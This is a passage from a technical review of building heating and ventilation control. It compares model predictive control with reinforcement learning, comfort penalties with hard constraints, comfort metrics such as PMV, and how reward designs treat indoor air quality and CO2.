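In MPC, the hard formulation used 6.8 percent more energy than the soft formulation at $w = 2$ and reduced the violation by a third. The Lagrangian version of SAC used 33 percent more energy than its soft counterpart and had 43 percent less violation. The Lagrangian version of DDPG used 30 percent more energy than its soft counterpart and had 11 percent less violation. Both Lagrangian learners also used 11 to 13 percent more energy than the existing PI controller, a PID controller without the term for how fast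 the error is changing. The PI controller's comfort score was poor partly because it had no forecasts. It didn't heat the house before the family returned, and half of its violation fell in the two hours after the band changed.

Every "hard" controller still violated the band, because no policy could reach zero violation. An episode could start with the room outside the band, and a house without cooling can't remove excess heat on demand. The Lagrangian update failed for the same reason. With $d = 0$, the estimated violation always exceeded the bound, so the multiplier could only rise, and it hit its cap of 100 in all ten training runs. The learners therefore became soft learners with a weight of 100. The cap, which looks like a technical setting, had set an exchange rate between violation and energy, with one kelvin-hour counting as much as 400 kWh. Liebeskind and colleagues acknowledge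 that the energy difference in reinforcement learning depends on this cap.

The main comparison is therefore mostly between a large weight and a very large one. It still shows how much energy the last bit of comfort can take. Between $w = 0.05$ and $0.4$, the house used roughly 0.1 to 0.6 kWh more for each additional kelvin-hour of violation it avoided. Between $w = 2$ and the hard formulation, it used about 13 kWh more per kelvin-hour with MPC, 25 with SAC and 75 with DDPG. The choice of algorithm mattered less. At $w = 2$, energy use differed by at most 2 percent among the three, although SAC and DDPG had about twice as much violation as MPC. MPC found the better trade-offs in the two cold test periods, and SAC in the mildest one.

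All of this evidence comes from simulation, and the study lists substantial limitations. It covers one building, one climate and one plant without cooling. The weather forecasts were perfect, and forecast errors might affect the two formulations differently. MPC also had better information than the learners. It used a model fitted to the simulation it controlled, estimates of the hidden wall and floor temperatures, and forecasts of the heat from people and appliances. The learners had none of these and had no access to past measurements. They trained on a fast copy of the simulator, though every reported number comes from the original. The MPC results vary slightly from run to run because the solver stops at a time limit.

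### The case for constraints and the case for penalties

The best argument for constraints is that nobody has to decide how heavily a violation should count against the other objectives. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, make this case for deep learning in general. A constraint states a level in units that people understand, so anyone can check whether the system meets it. A weight has no meaning on its own, and the same value can give different results in a different building or season. Lowering a weight relaxes the requirement, as raising a limit does, but it can be mistaken for routine tuning. In one of their tests, a classifier had to assign an average probability of at least 70 percent to one class. None of twenty fixed weights, spread over six orders of magnitude, hit that target, but a Lagrangian method hit it with fifteen of the same twenty values as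 its step size.

The most striking mathematical argument from Ramirez and colleagues does not apply to comfort rewards that penalize only violations of a limit. Suppose a designer wants to minimize $\cos x$ for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$, with the limit $\sin x \le 0.5$. The answer is $x = \pi/6$. But if the designer minimizes $\cos x + c \sin x$, every weight $c$ sends the solution to one end of the range, where it either breaks the limit or satisfies it but makes $\cos x$ larger than necessary. This happens because the objective penalizes all of $\sin x$. If it penalizes only the excess over 0.5, any weight above about 1.73 gives the right answer. Ramirez and colleagues therefore exempt penalties on violations from their critique, and the $c_k$ in the comfort reward is such a penalty. The worry about quietly lowering a weight still applies to buildings.

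One argument for penalties is that a penalized problem always has a solution, so the controller always has a command to send. A sweep over weights also produces a curve of energy against discomfort, which a facility manager can use to decide that avoiding the last few kelvin-hours of discomfort isn't worth 75 kWh each. A hard limit involves a similar trade-off, but nobody sees it without inspecting the multiplier. Ramirez and colleagues accept penalties for soft preferences and reserve constraints for requirements that nobody may trade away. They also note that a multiplier that never stops growing often means that the plant can't satisfy the constraint, as happened in the Brussels house.

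The risk of softening a limit also depends on the plant. Zeilinger and colleagues show that standard softening can remove MPC's stability guarantee, the proof that the plant will settle at its target. Losing the guarantee matters little for a house, which drifts toward the outdoor temperature and stops there, but more for a plant that is unstable without control, such as a vertically stretched plasma. The paper's own method restores the guarantee for linear systems by limiting how far the end of each plan may stray, while keeping the limits on commands hard.

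### Budgets of allowed violation

A middle course is to let people say how much violation they will accept. Shi and Jones (2026), in *User-specified Kelvin-hour budgets within model predictive control for energy-efficient buildings*, built an MPC controller around such a budget. The user picks an average violation $\alpha$ per time step, and the controller keeps a running account:

$$\eta_t = \eta_{t-1} + K_P\,(\alpha - v_t)$$

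Here $v_t$ is the violation, in kelvin-hours, that the sensors recorded in the latest step, and $K_P$ sets how strongly the controller reacts. When the account balance is positive, the controller widens the comfort band in its next plan. When the balance is zero or negative, it narrows the band by a safety margin based on its past prediction errors.

With 15-minute steps, a budget of 0.02 K h per step allows an average violation of 0.08 K. After 50 steps without a violation, the unused budget reaches 1 K h, which at the study's settings widens the band by 1 K minus the safety margin. The band can never extend more than 1 K past its nominal edges, although the plan can still leave the band if it incurs an ordinary slack penalty.

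Shi and Jones tested the controller in the same simulated Brussels house, during the two weeks around the peak heating load. Budgets of 0.02 and 0.05 K h per step produced average violations of 0.0198 and 0.0496, and three other kinds of prediction model gave almost the same figures. With the noisiest sensors and worst forecasts, the average violation under the looser budget was 0.043. An ordinary soft MPC with a weight of 2 also finished with an average violation near 0.02 and used slightly less energy, but it had a large violation early in the run.

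Allowing more discomfort seems to have saved little extra energy. At a budget of 0.005, the controller used 31.9 percent less energy than the existing controller and had 36 percent less violation. At 0.05, it had about seven times as much violation as the existing controller, but the energy saving rose only to 35.7 percent. Most of the saving came from better control, as it did in Li and Zhang's simulated office.

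They then ran the controller in an occupied house in Switzerland for six days at each of three budgets. The runs with budgets of 0.015 and 0.030 K h per step ended at 0.0145 and 0.0278. The run with a budget of 0.050 ended at only 0.0284, because the weather was so mild that the house stayed fairly warm with almost no heating. Two-day runs of ordinary soft MPC with weights of 50, 5 and 1 gave 0.0057, 0.0155 and 0.0537, which a resident could hardly have predicted from the weights.

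The violations were therefore measured in a real plant, but the house experiment gives no reliable estimate of energy savings. The heat pump's usual controller ran in February, and the budget runs took place between March and May. Under the strictest budget, the house used 14 percent less heat per day than under the usual controller. The weather was colder during that run but also much sunnier, and Shi and Jones do not compare the runs' energy use because the weather differed so much.

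A budget still limits an average, so it shares some of the weakness of a CMDP. In the Brussels simulation, the band drops to 16°C while the family is out on weekdays. Those hours rarely produce a violation, but they still add to the budget, and the controller can use that extra allowance when people are home. The house is occupied for about 61 percent of the week. If all the violation falls in occupied hours, an average of 0.08 K over the week is an average of 0.13 K over the time the family is home. Counting only occupied hours would remove the discrepancy. The Swiss trial avoided it by treating the controlled floor as occupied throughout.

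## Putting occupants' thermal comfort into the reward

A designer has to define discomfort as a number before penalizing or limiting it. The definitions range from a simple temperature deviation in degrees to a model of how the human body loses heat. They can give different results for the same room, and each leaves the controller different ways to save energy.

### Distance in degrees

The simplest definition penalizes the squared distance from a target temperature $T^*$. *Building2Building* (2026), a benchmark of thousands of simulated environments, averages this squared distance over a building's zones and allows the target to follow occupancy. A 4 K deviation is penalized sixteen times as heavily as a 1 K deviation. As with any squared penalty, a controller that is also penalized for energy use will settle slightly below the target in winter.

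Penalizing distance from a target temperature also treats extra warmth as discomfort, even in winter. In *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) set the heating target in an occupied house to 18°C from midnight to 6 a.m. and 20°C at all other hours. Their MPC penalized the absolute difference from the target. To reach 20°C by 6 a.m., it had to start heating while the target was still 18°C, which added to the discomfort penalty. The researchers therefore multiplied the discomfort weight by 0.2 at night.

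A comfort band avoids this problem by charging only for temperatures outside it. Ziadi, Rochd and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings*, used a common band of 20 to 26°C:

$$c(T) = \max(0,\; 20 - T,\; T - 26)$$

Every temperature inside the band is equally good under this formula, so the cheapest choice is usually 20°C in winter and 26°C in summer. Either setting leaves no margin for a sudden change in the weather or a room full of visitors.

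Ziadi and colleagues tested the formula in a simulation of eight zones at a research site in Morocco. Over a year, an SAC learner used 27.6 percent less energy than the rule-based controller. At least one zone was outside the band in 37.8 percent of time steps under the learner, compared with 46.6 percent under the rules. But the smallest zones could still be very uncomfortable. Zone 6, where eight people share 16 m², accumulated 10,713 K h of violation, equivalent to being 1.2 K outside the band all year. The median zone had 4,513 K h.

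Ziadi and colleagues attribute this to the crowding, which heats the zone faster than the learner anticipates. The reward probably contributed too, since it weights violations in all eight zones equally. Zone 6 therefore gets one eighth of the weight in the comfort term, although it holds 23 percent of the occupants. The controller already receives the number of people in each zone, so a designer could weight the violations by that number.

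### Averages over rooms

Designers who want one comfort number for a whole building can average the rooms' temperatures or their violations of the comfort band. Two rooms at 17 and 25°C have an average temperature of 21°C, which is well inside the band, but an average violation of 1.5 K. Averaging the temperatures hides the violations because the cold room cancels the warm one. A controller may use average temperature even if nobody chose it. In the house that Mulayim and colleagues heated, for example, the temperature sensor was in the return duct, where air from the rooms mixes.

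An average of violations can still hide one uncomfortable room. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control*, Manjavacas, Suárez-Caro and colleagues (2026) trained a controller for a house in Madrid with a reward based on the mean violation $v$ over all zones. In simulation, one bedroom fell as much as 2 K below its limit in the coldest months, while the other rooms had only minor violations. In a house with seven zones, one room that is 2 K too cold adds 0.29 K to the mean, the same as if every room were 0.29 K too cold, which hardly anyone would notice.

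Their reward also has a less obvious weakness:

$$r = -\left(\frac{a P}{\sqrt{1+v}} + b v\right)$$

Here $P$ is the heat pump's power, and $a$ and $b$ are the coefficients on energy and discomfort, each a weight multiplied by a scaling factor. The square root reduces the energy penalty when rooms are uncomfortable, so that the controller will heat them. But this also offsets part of the penalty for discomfort. Near zero violation, each additional degree reduces the energy penalty by $aP/2$ and adds a comfort penalty of $b$. At a given power, a slightly uncomfortable house therefore scores better than a comfortable one whenever $aP$ exceeds $2b$. The Madrid controller's reward gave energy three times the weight of comfort, which makes this more likely. This effect is an inference from the formula, and it evidently didn't dominate in the simulation, where most rooms stayed in their bands nearly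 all the time.

### A band that follows the weather

People dress for the season and tolerate warmer rooms in hot weather. The adaptive comfort model expresses this as a neutral temperature that depends on the average outdoor temperature $T_{rm}$. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues give the formula as

$$T_n = 0.31\,T_{rm} + 17.8$$

in degrees Celsius. An outdoor average of 10°C gives a neutral temperature of 20.9°C, and an average of 30°C gives 27.1°C. The conventional alternative is a fixed 20°C in winter and 24°C in summer. Standard 55 of ASHRAE, the American society of heating and cooling engineers, extends the adaptive band 3.5 K either side of neutral, where it expects 80 percent of people to find the temperature acceptable. At an outdoor average of 30°C, a controller could then let the rooms reach 30.6°C without a penalty.

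The standard limits the model to buildings where people can open windows and no mechanical cooling is running. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues cite energy savings of 30 to 50 percent from occupancy-driven adaptive thermostats, "even in air-conditioned buildings". That figure may well be right, but the comfort evidence behind the model doesn't automatically apply to people in a sealed office.

### Fanger's predicted mean vote

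The Danish engineer Povl Ole Fanger took a different approach in 1970 and modeled the body's heat balance. His predicted mean vote (PMV) estimates how a large group of people would rate a room on a scale from −3 (cold) to +3 (hot), with 0 as neutral. It has six inputs: air temperature, the average temperature of the surrounding surfaces (mean radiant temperature), air speed, humidity, physical activity and clothing. The formula is

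$$\text{PMV} = \left(0.303\,e^{-0.036M} + 0.028\right) L$$

where $M$ is the heat the body produces, in watts per square meter of skin, and $L$ is the thermal load. The load is the heat produced minus the heat the body would lose in that room if its skin temperature and sweating were at comfortable levels. A second formula converts the vote into the predicted percentage dissatisfied (PPD):

$$\text{PPD} = 100 - 95\,\exp\left(-0.03353\,\text{PMV}^4 - 0.2179\,\text{PMV}^2\right)$$

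An office worker wears light summer clothes in a room at 26°C, with 50 percent humidity, nearly still air and walls at air temperature. Desk work produces about 69.8 W/m² of heat, so the bracketed term is 0.0525. The body would lose about 62.5 W/m² under comfortable conditions. The difference, $L$, is 7.3 W/m², which gives a PMV of 0.38 and a PPD of 8 percent.

The next table varies the other inputs at the same humidity. Activity is in mets, where 1 met is the heat output of a person sitting still. Clothing is in clo, where 0.5 is a light summer outfit and 1.0 is a typical indoor winter outfit.

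| Room | Air speed | Activity | Clothing | PMV | PPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20°C | 0.1 m/s | 1.2 met | 1.0 clo | −0.3 | 7% |
| 20°C | 0.1 m/s | 1.2 met | 0.5 clo | −1.4 | 47% |
| 26°C | 0.1 m/s | 1.2 met | 0.5 clo | 0.4 | 8% |
| 26°C | 0.3 m/s | 1.2 met | 0.5 clo | 0.0 | 5% |
| 26°C | 0.1 m/s | 1.6 met | 0.5 clo | 0.9 | 21% |

By this measure, both ends of the 20 to 26°C band are fine for people who dress for the season, but nearly half of people in summer clothes would be dissatisfied at 20°C. The band would allow an air-conditioning controller to cool to 20°C in summer, though it normally wouldn't because that costs more.

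Humidity has a fairly small effect on thermal comfort. At 26°C, raising relative humidity from 30 to 70 percent increases the PMV by about 0.3, roughly as much as warming the room by one degree.

Ordinary buildings have sensors for air temperature and sometimes humidity. Few have sensors for radiant temperature or air speed, and practically none have a way to measure activity or clothing. Ziadi and colleagues kept their linear penalty partly because their testbed lacked the sensors PMV needs. Designers who use PMV anyway usually fill in the missing inputs with constants. In the table, changing only the assumed clothing moved PMV by 1.1 points.

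PMV also gives a controller new ways to score well. *HVAC control based on reinforcement learning and fuzzy reasoning* (2024) describes a learner that could set the temperature, flow rate and velocity of the supply air. It learned to blow the air faster, which gave the same PMV with less cooling of the room. Compared with learners that controlled only the supply temperature, it saved 6.16 percent more in energy costs and improved comfort by 15.15 percent. Many people like moving air in a warm room, but someone directly in its path may feel a draft. PMV describes the body as a whole, so it would not reflect a cold neck. ISO 7730, the international standard for PMV, has a separate index for drafts.

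PMV also assumes steady conditions. A room could swing from slightly cool to slightly warm every half hour and still keep its PMV within the common limits of −0.5 and 0.5. Standard 55 sets separate limits on such changes, including a maximum of 2.2 K in one hour. A reward with only a PMV term, or only a comfort band, omits both penalties.

### Hours when nobody is home

Many rewards relax or drop the comfort term when the building is empty. Liebeskind and colleagues widened the band, while Li and Zhang dropped the term outside occupied hours in their simulated office. This is often sensible, because heating an empty house to 21°C wastes energy. But without a comfort term, the reward no longer discourages freezing pipes or damp walls, so it needs a separate minimum temperature to protect the building.

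The occupancy schedule also has to be right. In the Moroccan simulation, seven of the 35 occupants (20 percent) are at home between 8 a.m. and 5 p.m. If a designer treated those hours as unoccupied, the reward would ignore their comfort during that time, even if the sensors measured the temperature correctly.

Even with a correct occupancy schedule, the controller has to start heating before people return. The reward penalizes a cold room only once they are back, so the controller's horizon must be long enough to include that penalty. Otherwise the controller saves energy while the house is empty, and people come home to a cold house.

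### How designers choose the weights

Liebeskind and colleagues cite 68 reward structures whose weights were chosen by trial and error. That count comes from Eisuke Togashi's December 2025 review of reward design for HVAC control, which covered 79 studies. One study can contain several reward structures, so the 68 may come from fewer than 68 studies, but the count still suggests that trial and error is the normal method.

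Weights chosen this way are hard to reuse. Zaregarizi and Yavari (2026), in *PIRS*, note that most of the rewards Togashi reviewed were specific to one problem and rarely carried over to other building types or climates. One reason, according to *Building2Building*, is that the size of the energy term depends on the equipment and the building. *Building2Building* therefore rescales both terms to similar magnitudes everywhere, so that a single weight can express the same trade-off in different buildings.

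Trial and error also makes it hard to tell what a better definition of comfort contributes, because designers tend to change the weights at the same time. In PIRS, released in May 2026, Zaregarizi and Yavari tried to separate the two effects. They trained SAC learners on five simulated homes with batteries and air conditioning. Two of the rewards used the same weights of 0.6 on energy, 0.2 on comfort and 0.2 on a term for electricity price or carbon. One defined comfort as distance outside a band around the setpoint, and the other as $1 - |\text{PMV}|/3$. The results are averages over five training runs, relative to a rule-based controller, and lower is better.

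| Measure (rule-based controller = 1) | Setpoint band | PMV |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity cost | 1.112 | 1.150 |
| Carbon emissions | 1.092 | 1.134 |
| Electricity use | 1.032 | 1.081 |
| Ramping (abrupt changes in load) | 1.548 | 1.775 |
| Daily peak | 0.963 | 1.063 |

PMV did worse on all five measures. Zaregarizi and Yavari describe the cost and carbon results as on par, which is arguable, but the difference in ramping is more than three times the larger standard deviation. They emphasize that PMV clearly beat two other rewards, one with only an energy term and one that used the distance from 21°C. But those rewards had different weights, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of how comfort was defined. The setpoint band, which doesn't use PMV, beat them by even more.

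The simulator didn't provide indoor temperatures, so Zaregarizi and Yavari calculated PMV from the outdoor temperature. They acknowledge this and argue that the comparison remains valid because every learned controller used the same substitute. But a controller can't change the weather, and the study fixed the air speed, activity and clothing in advance. The controller's commands therefore couldn't affect the comfort term, and adding such a term to a reward doesn't change which policy is best. The differences between the columns probably come from how the two terms disturbed the training, which ended after less than six simulated years. None of the five measures concerns comfort, so PIRS doesn't show whether a PMV reward makes rooms more comfortable.

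### Complaints in an occupied house

Mulayim and colleagues ran MPC and a reinforcement learner for one month each in a house in West Lafayette, Indiana, and gathered evidence from people as well as thermostats. After adjusting for weather, MPC used 18.1 percent less heat-pump energy than a constant setpoint (95 percent confidence interval 4.4 to 30.9 percent) and the learner used 20.9 percent less (2.6 to 38.3 percent), so the two savings are practically indistinguishable.

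Comfort differed more. The average PPD, calculated with assumed values for clothing and activity, was 7.3 percent with the constant setpoint, 9.9 percent with MPC and 14 percent with the learner. The MPC average was close to the controller's 10 percent limit because every 12 hours the controller searched for the lowest discomfort weight that would keep the predicted PPD below that limit. The MPC figure is therefore not independent evidence of comfort.

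The occupants reported discomfort three times while the learner was running, once during its first adjustment period and twice around the middle of the month. On the two later occasions, the controller had set the thermostat to 18°C and the room was at 18°C, so a log of the difference between them would have shown no error. If the two months had been equally comfortable and the reports were independent, there would still have been a one-in-eight chance of all three falling in the learner's month. The reports are weak evidence by themselves, but they are consistent with the lower temperatures.

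The rooms were cold even though the learner's reward charged \$3 for each kelvin-hour away from the target, the local price of 20 kWh of electricity. The learner didn't minimize this charge directly. It planned each hour with a simpler internal cost function, first fitted to the behavior of an earlier controller, and used the reward only to adjust that function gradually. The internal weight on temperature rose throughout the month. The reward alone would therefore have been a misleading guide to how the controller would treat the occupants in its first weeks.

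### Whose comfort PMV predicts

A common objection to PMV is that it predicts individuals' sensations poorly. Toby Cheung, Stefano Schiavon and colleagues tested PMV in 2019 against ASHRAE's global database of comfort surveys. It matched the sensation a person reported only 34 percent of the time, with an average error of about one point on the scale, the difference between neutral and slightly warm. A PMV of 1 corresponds to a PPD of 26 percent.

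Fanger designed PMV to predict the average response of a large group, and the PPD formula based on it predicts that 5 percent of people will be dissatisfied even at a PMV of zero. This is a reasonable defense of using PMV in an open-plan office, but a poor one in a house with four people. The 2019 analysis weakens the defense even for offices, because PPD also failed to predict the share of people who were dissatisfied.

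Personal comfort models are meant to solve this by learning what one person prefers. *From Thermal Preference Prediction to Adaptive Thermal Intervention* (2026) combines such predictions, based on body and room sensors, with several reinforcement learners. Under one of its predictors, a simple learner that considers only the immediate result changed the temperature in 18 percent of its decisions and had a comfort score of 0.700. A second learner changed it in only 2 percent of its decisions and scored 0.668, while a third changed it in more than 60 percent and scored about 0.678, so more frequent changes did not reliably improve comfort. These tests used a preference model in place of the person, so the controllers were still optimizing a prediction, although a more personal one than PMV.

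Thermostat adjustments come directly from the occupants. Some researchers have trained controllers in simulation using only the adjustments of simulated people. When real people don't adjust the thermostat, it is hard to tell why, because they may be comfortable, asleep, away or unable to reach it. In the Madrid house, the occupants chose a comfort range for each room and could change it at any time, but they mostly left the ranges alone during the thirteen-day trial, perhaps because they were satisfied or because they weren't paying attention.

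Making the number of adjustments part of the reward is also risky. A controller could reduce adjustments by saving energy while people sleep, or by responding so slowly that occupants stop trying. Letting adjustments change the comfort band, as the Madrid controller did, is probably safer because the controller then gains nothing from discouraging them.

Complaints have the same weakness, and they are rarer. If each uncomfortable hour has a 1 percent chance of producing a complaint, there is a 37 percent chance that 100 such hours will pass without one. A month without complaints from one house is therefore only weak evidence of comfort, although a complaint can reveal a problem that doesn't show up in the temperature log.

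## Ventilation and indoor air quality as costs outside the objective

A room can be at 21°C, with a PMV near zero, and still have stale air. Neither comfort bands nor PMV accounts for air quality, so a reward that combines either of them with energy use has no term for fresh air. A controller with such a reward may still ventilate well, depending on the weather and on limits imposed elsewhere in the building's control system.

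### The price of outdoor air

When outdoor air enters a building, it pushes out indoor air that the plant has already heated or cooled. In winter the extra heating load is

$$P = \rho\, c_p\, Q\,(T_{in} - T_{out})$$

where $Q$ is the flow of outdoor air, $\rho$ is the density of air (1.2 kg/m³) and $c_p$ is its heat capacity (1,005 J per kilogram and kelvin). When it is 20 K colder outside than inside, 200 L/s of outdoor air adds about 4.8 kW to the heating load, and 50 L/s adds about 1.2 kW. A controller that closes the damper from the first flow to the second saves 3.6 kW of heat. The room stays at the same temperature, because the heating coil simply has less to do. The energy term improves and the comfort term doesn't change.

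In humid summers, most of the cooling load from ventilation comes from moisture in the outdoor air. Bringing 200 L/s of air from 32°C and 60 percent relative humidity to room conditions of 24°C and 50 percent takes about 7.3 kW of cooling, roughly three quarters of it to remove water.

Many air handlers have an economizer, a control that opens the outdoor-air damper when the air outside is cool and dry enough to replace mechanical cooling. In such mild weather, an energy-only reward favors more fresh air than people need for breathing. Stale air is therefore a concern mainly on hot, humid or cold days.

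*Reinforcement Learning (RL) Meets Urban Climate Modeling* (2025) uses a reward that combines energy use with thermal discomfort but omits indoor air quality. Its agent chooses a heating setpoint, a cooling setpoint and a ventilation intensity between 0.3 and 0.5. When heating or cooling outdoor air takes a lot of energy, only the lower bound of 0.3 protects indoor air quality.

### The carbon dioxide balance

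People breathe out carbon dioxide (CO2) at a fairly steady rate, so its concentration shows how much fresh air they are getting. Let $C$ be the fraction of CO2 in a well-mixed room of volume $V$, with $N$ people who each emit $G$ liters per second:

$$V\frac{dC}{dt} = N G - Q\,(C - C_{out})$$

The concentration stops changing when the two terms on the right are equal, which gives

$$C = C_{out} + \frac{N G}{Q}$$

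Suppose 20 people in a room each emit 0.005 L/s of carbon dioxide (CO2), and the outdoor air contains 420 parts per million (ppm). The room's CO2 concentration settles at 920 ppm with 200 L/s of fresh air and at 2,420 ppm with 50 L/s.

After ventilation is cut, CO2 takes a while to reach its new steady level. In a 200 m³ classroom, cutting the flow from 200 to 50 L/s raises the concentration past 1,000 ppm in about four minutes, to about 1,220 ppm after 15 minutes and to 1,810 ppm after an hour. A controller that looks only 15 minutes ahead would account for a fifth of the eventual rise, even if its reward had a CO2 term.

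### What carbon dioxide does and does not indicate

*Occupant Interactions and Effectiveness of Natural Ventilation Strategies in Contemporary New Housing* traces the usual CO2 limit of 1,000 ppm to Max von Pettenkofer, a nineteenth-century German hygienist, and describes CO2 as a surrogate for the odors and other substances that people give off. The limit corresponds to about 8 L/s of fresh air per person. According to *Bad Air Can Also Kill*, CO2 itself does harm by displacing oxygen only above about 5,000 ppm. Researchers have linked lower concentrations to headaches and sleepiness, but other substances that build up in badly ventilated rooms may be responsible.

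CO2 is a poor indicator of pollutants that don't come from people. Furniture, carpets and paint release vapors continuously, so if the dampers close overnight, the vapors accumulate while CO2 drifts down toward the outdoor level. Fine particles often come from outside, so opening the damper on a smoggy day lowers indoor CO2 but brings in more particles. Humidity also has to be measured separately.

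Infection is harder still, because the pathogens themselves are difficult to measure in real time. *Determining the reliability of the Vitalight CO2 Monitor* gives this as the reason why standards regulate ventilation and filtration instead. The standard estimate of airborne infection risk is the Wells-Riley formula:

$$P_{inf} = 1 - \exp\left(-\frac{I q p t}{Q_c}\right)$$

Here $I$ is the number of infectious people, $q$ the rate at which each emits infectious doses, $p$ the breathing rate of everyone else, $t$ the exposure time and $Q_c$ the flow of clean air. Suppose one person emits 10 doses an hour and the others breathe 0.5 m³ an hour for eight hours. Each of them has a 5 percent risk of infection at 200 L/s and a 20 percent risk at 50 L/s. Adding an air purifier that supplies 150 L/s of particle-free air to the 50 L/s room brings the risk back to 5 percent, but CO2 stays at 2,420 ppm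 because the filter doesn't remove it. A room can therefore exceed a CO2 limit without a higher infection risk, and a more contagious disease would raise the risk even at 920 ppm.

Some places set a stricter CO2 limit to reduce the risk of infection. In a care home for US veterans, *Transmission of Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome Coronavirus 2 Among Residents and Employees* followed Centers for Disease Control and Prevention advice in treating readings above 800 ppm as a sign that ventilation needed attention. Keeping CO2 at that level takes about 13 L/s of outdoor air per person.

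### Minimum airflow as an action constraint

ASHRAE Standard 62.1, the main American ventilation standard for buildings other than homes, sets its basic requirement as an airflow:

$$Q_{min} = R_p N + R_a A$$

$A$ is the floor area. In an office, $R_p$ is 2.5 L/s per person and $R_a$ is 0.3 L/s per square meter. The area term covers emissions from the building itself. Designers then raise the result if air mixes poorly in the room or if one air handler serves several zones with different needs.

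An office can meet the airflow requirement and still exceed 1,000 ppm of CO2. For 20 people in 400 m², the formula gives 170 L/s, and CO2 settles at about 1,010 ppm. For the same people in 200 m², the requirement drops to 110 L/s, and CO2 settles at about 1,330 ppm.

For a learned controller, the minimum becomes a limit on its commands. If $x$ is the outdoor share of the supply air and $Q_s$ is the total supply flow, the controller may only send commands for which

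$$x\,Q_s \ge R_p N + R_a A.$$

Given the airflow and the number of people, software can check this action constraint before sending a command. A 1,000 ppm limit is an observation constraint, so the controller has to predict whether a command will break it.

Demand-controlled ventilation uses a head count or a CO2 sensor to reduce airflow when fewer people are present. If half the people leave the 400 m² office, the requirement falls only from 170 to 145 L/s, because the carpets still emit pollutants that ventilation must dilute.

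### Learned controllers with air-quality terms

Shioda, Terashima and Nagai (2026), in *Evaluating Rollout-Verified Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of a Reasoning Model*, simulated a four-zone office in Tokyo over five summer weekdays. Their reinforcement learner set the zone dampers, outdoor-air damper, chilled-water valve and fan every five minutes. Its reward fell by 0.2 a minute for each kilowatt of power. A smooth penalty centered on 1,000 ppm rose to 0.5 a minute as CO2 increased in the worst zone, and a second penalty subtracted another 10 a minute above 1,100 ppm. The first penalty was therefore equivalent to at most 2.5 kW of power, and the second to another 50 kW. The whole system averaged about 8 kW, so the second penalty worked almost like a hard constraint.

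They also tested GPT-5, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI, giving it a written description of the equipment and limits but no training on the building. The baseline followed ASHRAE's published control sequences, with an added CO2 loop.

| Controller | Electricity (kWh) | Outdoor air (kg) | Time at or below 1,000 ppm | Excess (ppm·h) | Peak (ppm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 417 | 69,378 | 97.29% | 124.8 | 1,083 |
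| Reinforcement learner | 399 | 73,472 | 99.98% | 0.2 | 1,007 |
| GPT-5 | 388 | 63,963 | 94.95% | 52.8 | 1,033 |

The reinforcement learner used 4.5 percent less electricity than the baseline and brought in 5.9 percent more outdoor air. It saved energy mostly at the fan and the chiller, so the baseline must have been wasting some there. GPT-5 saved more electricity and brought in 7.8 percent less outdoor air than the baseline. Under GPT-5, indoor air was above 1,000 ppm for more of the time than under the baseline, but exceeded that level by smaller amounts.

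Part of GPT-5's result may come from how Shioda and colleagues set its CO2 limits. In early runs, when the prompt gave only a 1,000 ppm target, GPT-5 kept CO2 near 900 ppm. They then added a separate upper limit of 1,050 ppm. The baseline aimed for 950 ppm. Shioda and colleagues didn't test how much these settings affected the result, and their simulator doesn't represent a particular building.

Guo, Ham and colleagues (2025) also penalized fine particles in *Deep reinforcement learning control for co-optimizing energy consumption*. They simulated a six-person office, based on a test room at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, with weather and pollution data from Seoul. The reward subtracted 1 for each kilowatt-hour, 1 for each 15-minute step with CO2 at or above 1,000 ppm, and 1 for each step with fine particles at or above 10 µg/m³. The learned controller used 21.4 percent less energy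 than fixed rules and lowered CO2.

On hot or humid days, the controller opened the outdoor-air damper just enough to keep CO2 acceptable, which fits the incentive described above. Only the CO2 term in the reward kept it from letting in less air. That penalty is flat, so it is the same at 1,001 ppm as at 2,000 ppm. This probably did little harm in a six-person office, where cooling the necessary fresh air for 15 minutes takes less than 1 kWh. In a large hall with the same penalty, the controller might earn a higher reward by exceeding the limit, and the penalty would then do nothing to keep CO2 close to it.

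Guo and colleagues also tried MPC with the same objective. It used 18.6 percent less energy than the learner, but they attribute most of the difference to violations of the comfort and air-quality limits. The MPC had no forecast of the heat from people and equipment. This is the clearest simulated example of an energy saving that came partly from worse air quality, even though air quality was in the objective.

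A single CO2 reading may not represent the air people breathe. Bian and Shi (2025), in *Data-driven operator learning for energy-efficient building control*, modeled the airflow in a San Diego classroom in three dimensions. One of their comparison controllers used simple demand-controlled ventilation, which sets the airflow in proportion to the number of people. With 15 people in a room designed for 80, it ran the vents at 19 percent of their maximum. After half an hour, the mean concentration at head height was 713 ppm but the worst spot had reached 1,623 ppm, so a sensor reporting the mean would have shown no problem. Their own controller, which used a learned model of the whole CO2 field, kept the worst spot at 950 ppm but needed about three times the airflow.

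### Air quality when nobody rewarded it

*A Unified Python Framework for Direct PPO-based Control of AHUs* (Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing what happens to air quality when the reward ignores it. The learner controlled the airflow in a simulated building with 70 to 150 people, and its reward was the negative squared distance from 22°C. In the first version, a fixed share of the supply air came from outdoors (the paper gives both 40 and 50 percent). CO2 stayed below 910 ppm, and the building used 2,762 kWh of cooling in a day.

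In the second version, separate software calculated the minimum fresh air needed to meet a CO2 limit of 1,000 ppm and overrode the learner if it set a lower amount. An economizer added more fresh air when the weather was suitable. Cooling energy fell by 5.5 percent to 2,609 kWh. The override protected the limit but let CO2 rise to follow it, which used up the margin below 1,000 ppm. The paper describes this version as having the lowest CO2, but its results show the opposite.

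The simulation assumes that each person emits 0.01 L/s of CO2, twice the usual figure for office work. With the usual figure, the same airflow would give about 700 ppm of CO2, so the mistake is on the safe side. If the simulation had assumed half the usual figure instead, people would get too little fresh air while the software reported compliance.

No published trial in an occupied building seems to have measured worse air under a learned controller whose reward ignored air quality. There is also hardly any field evidence that such controllers keep the air safe, because the trials rarely measured air quality. *Sub-hourly measurement datasets from 6 real buildings* includes a side-by-side test of a reinforcement learner and a baseline in two identical rooms with outdoor-air dampers. The occupants were heated mannequins, which don't exhale carbon dioxide, and the listed room sensors recorded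 temperature, light and humidity.

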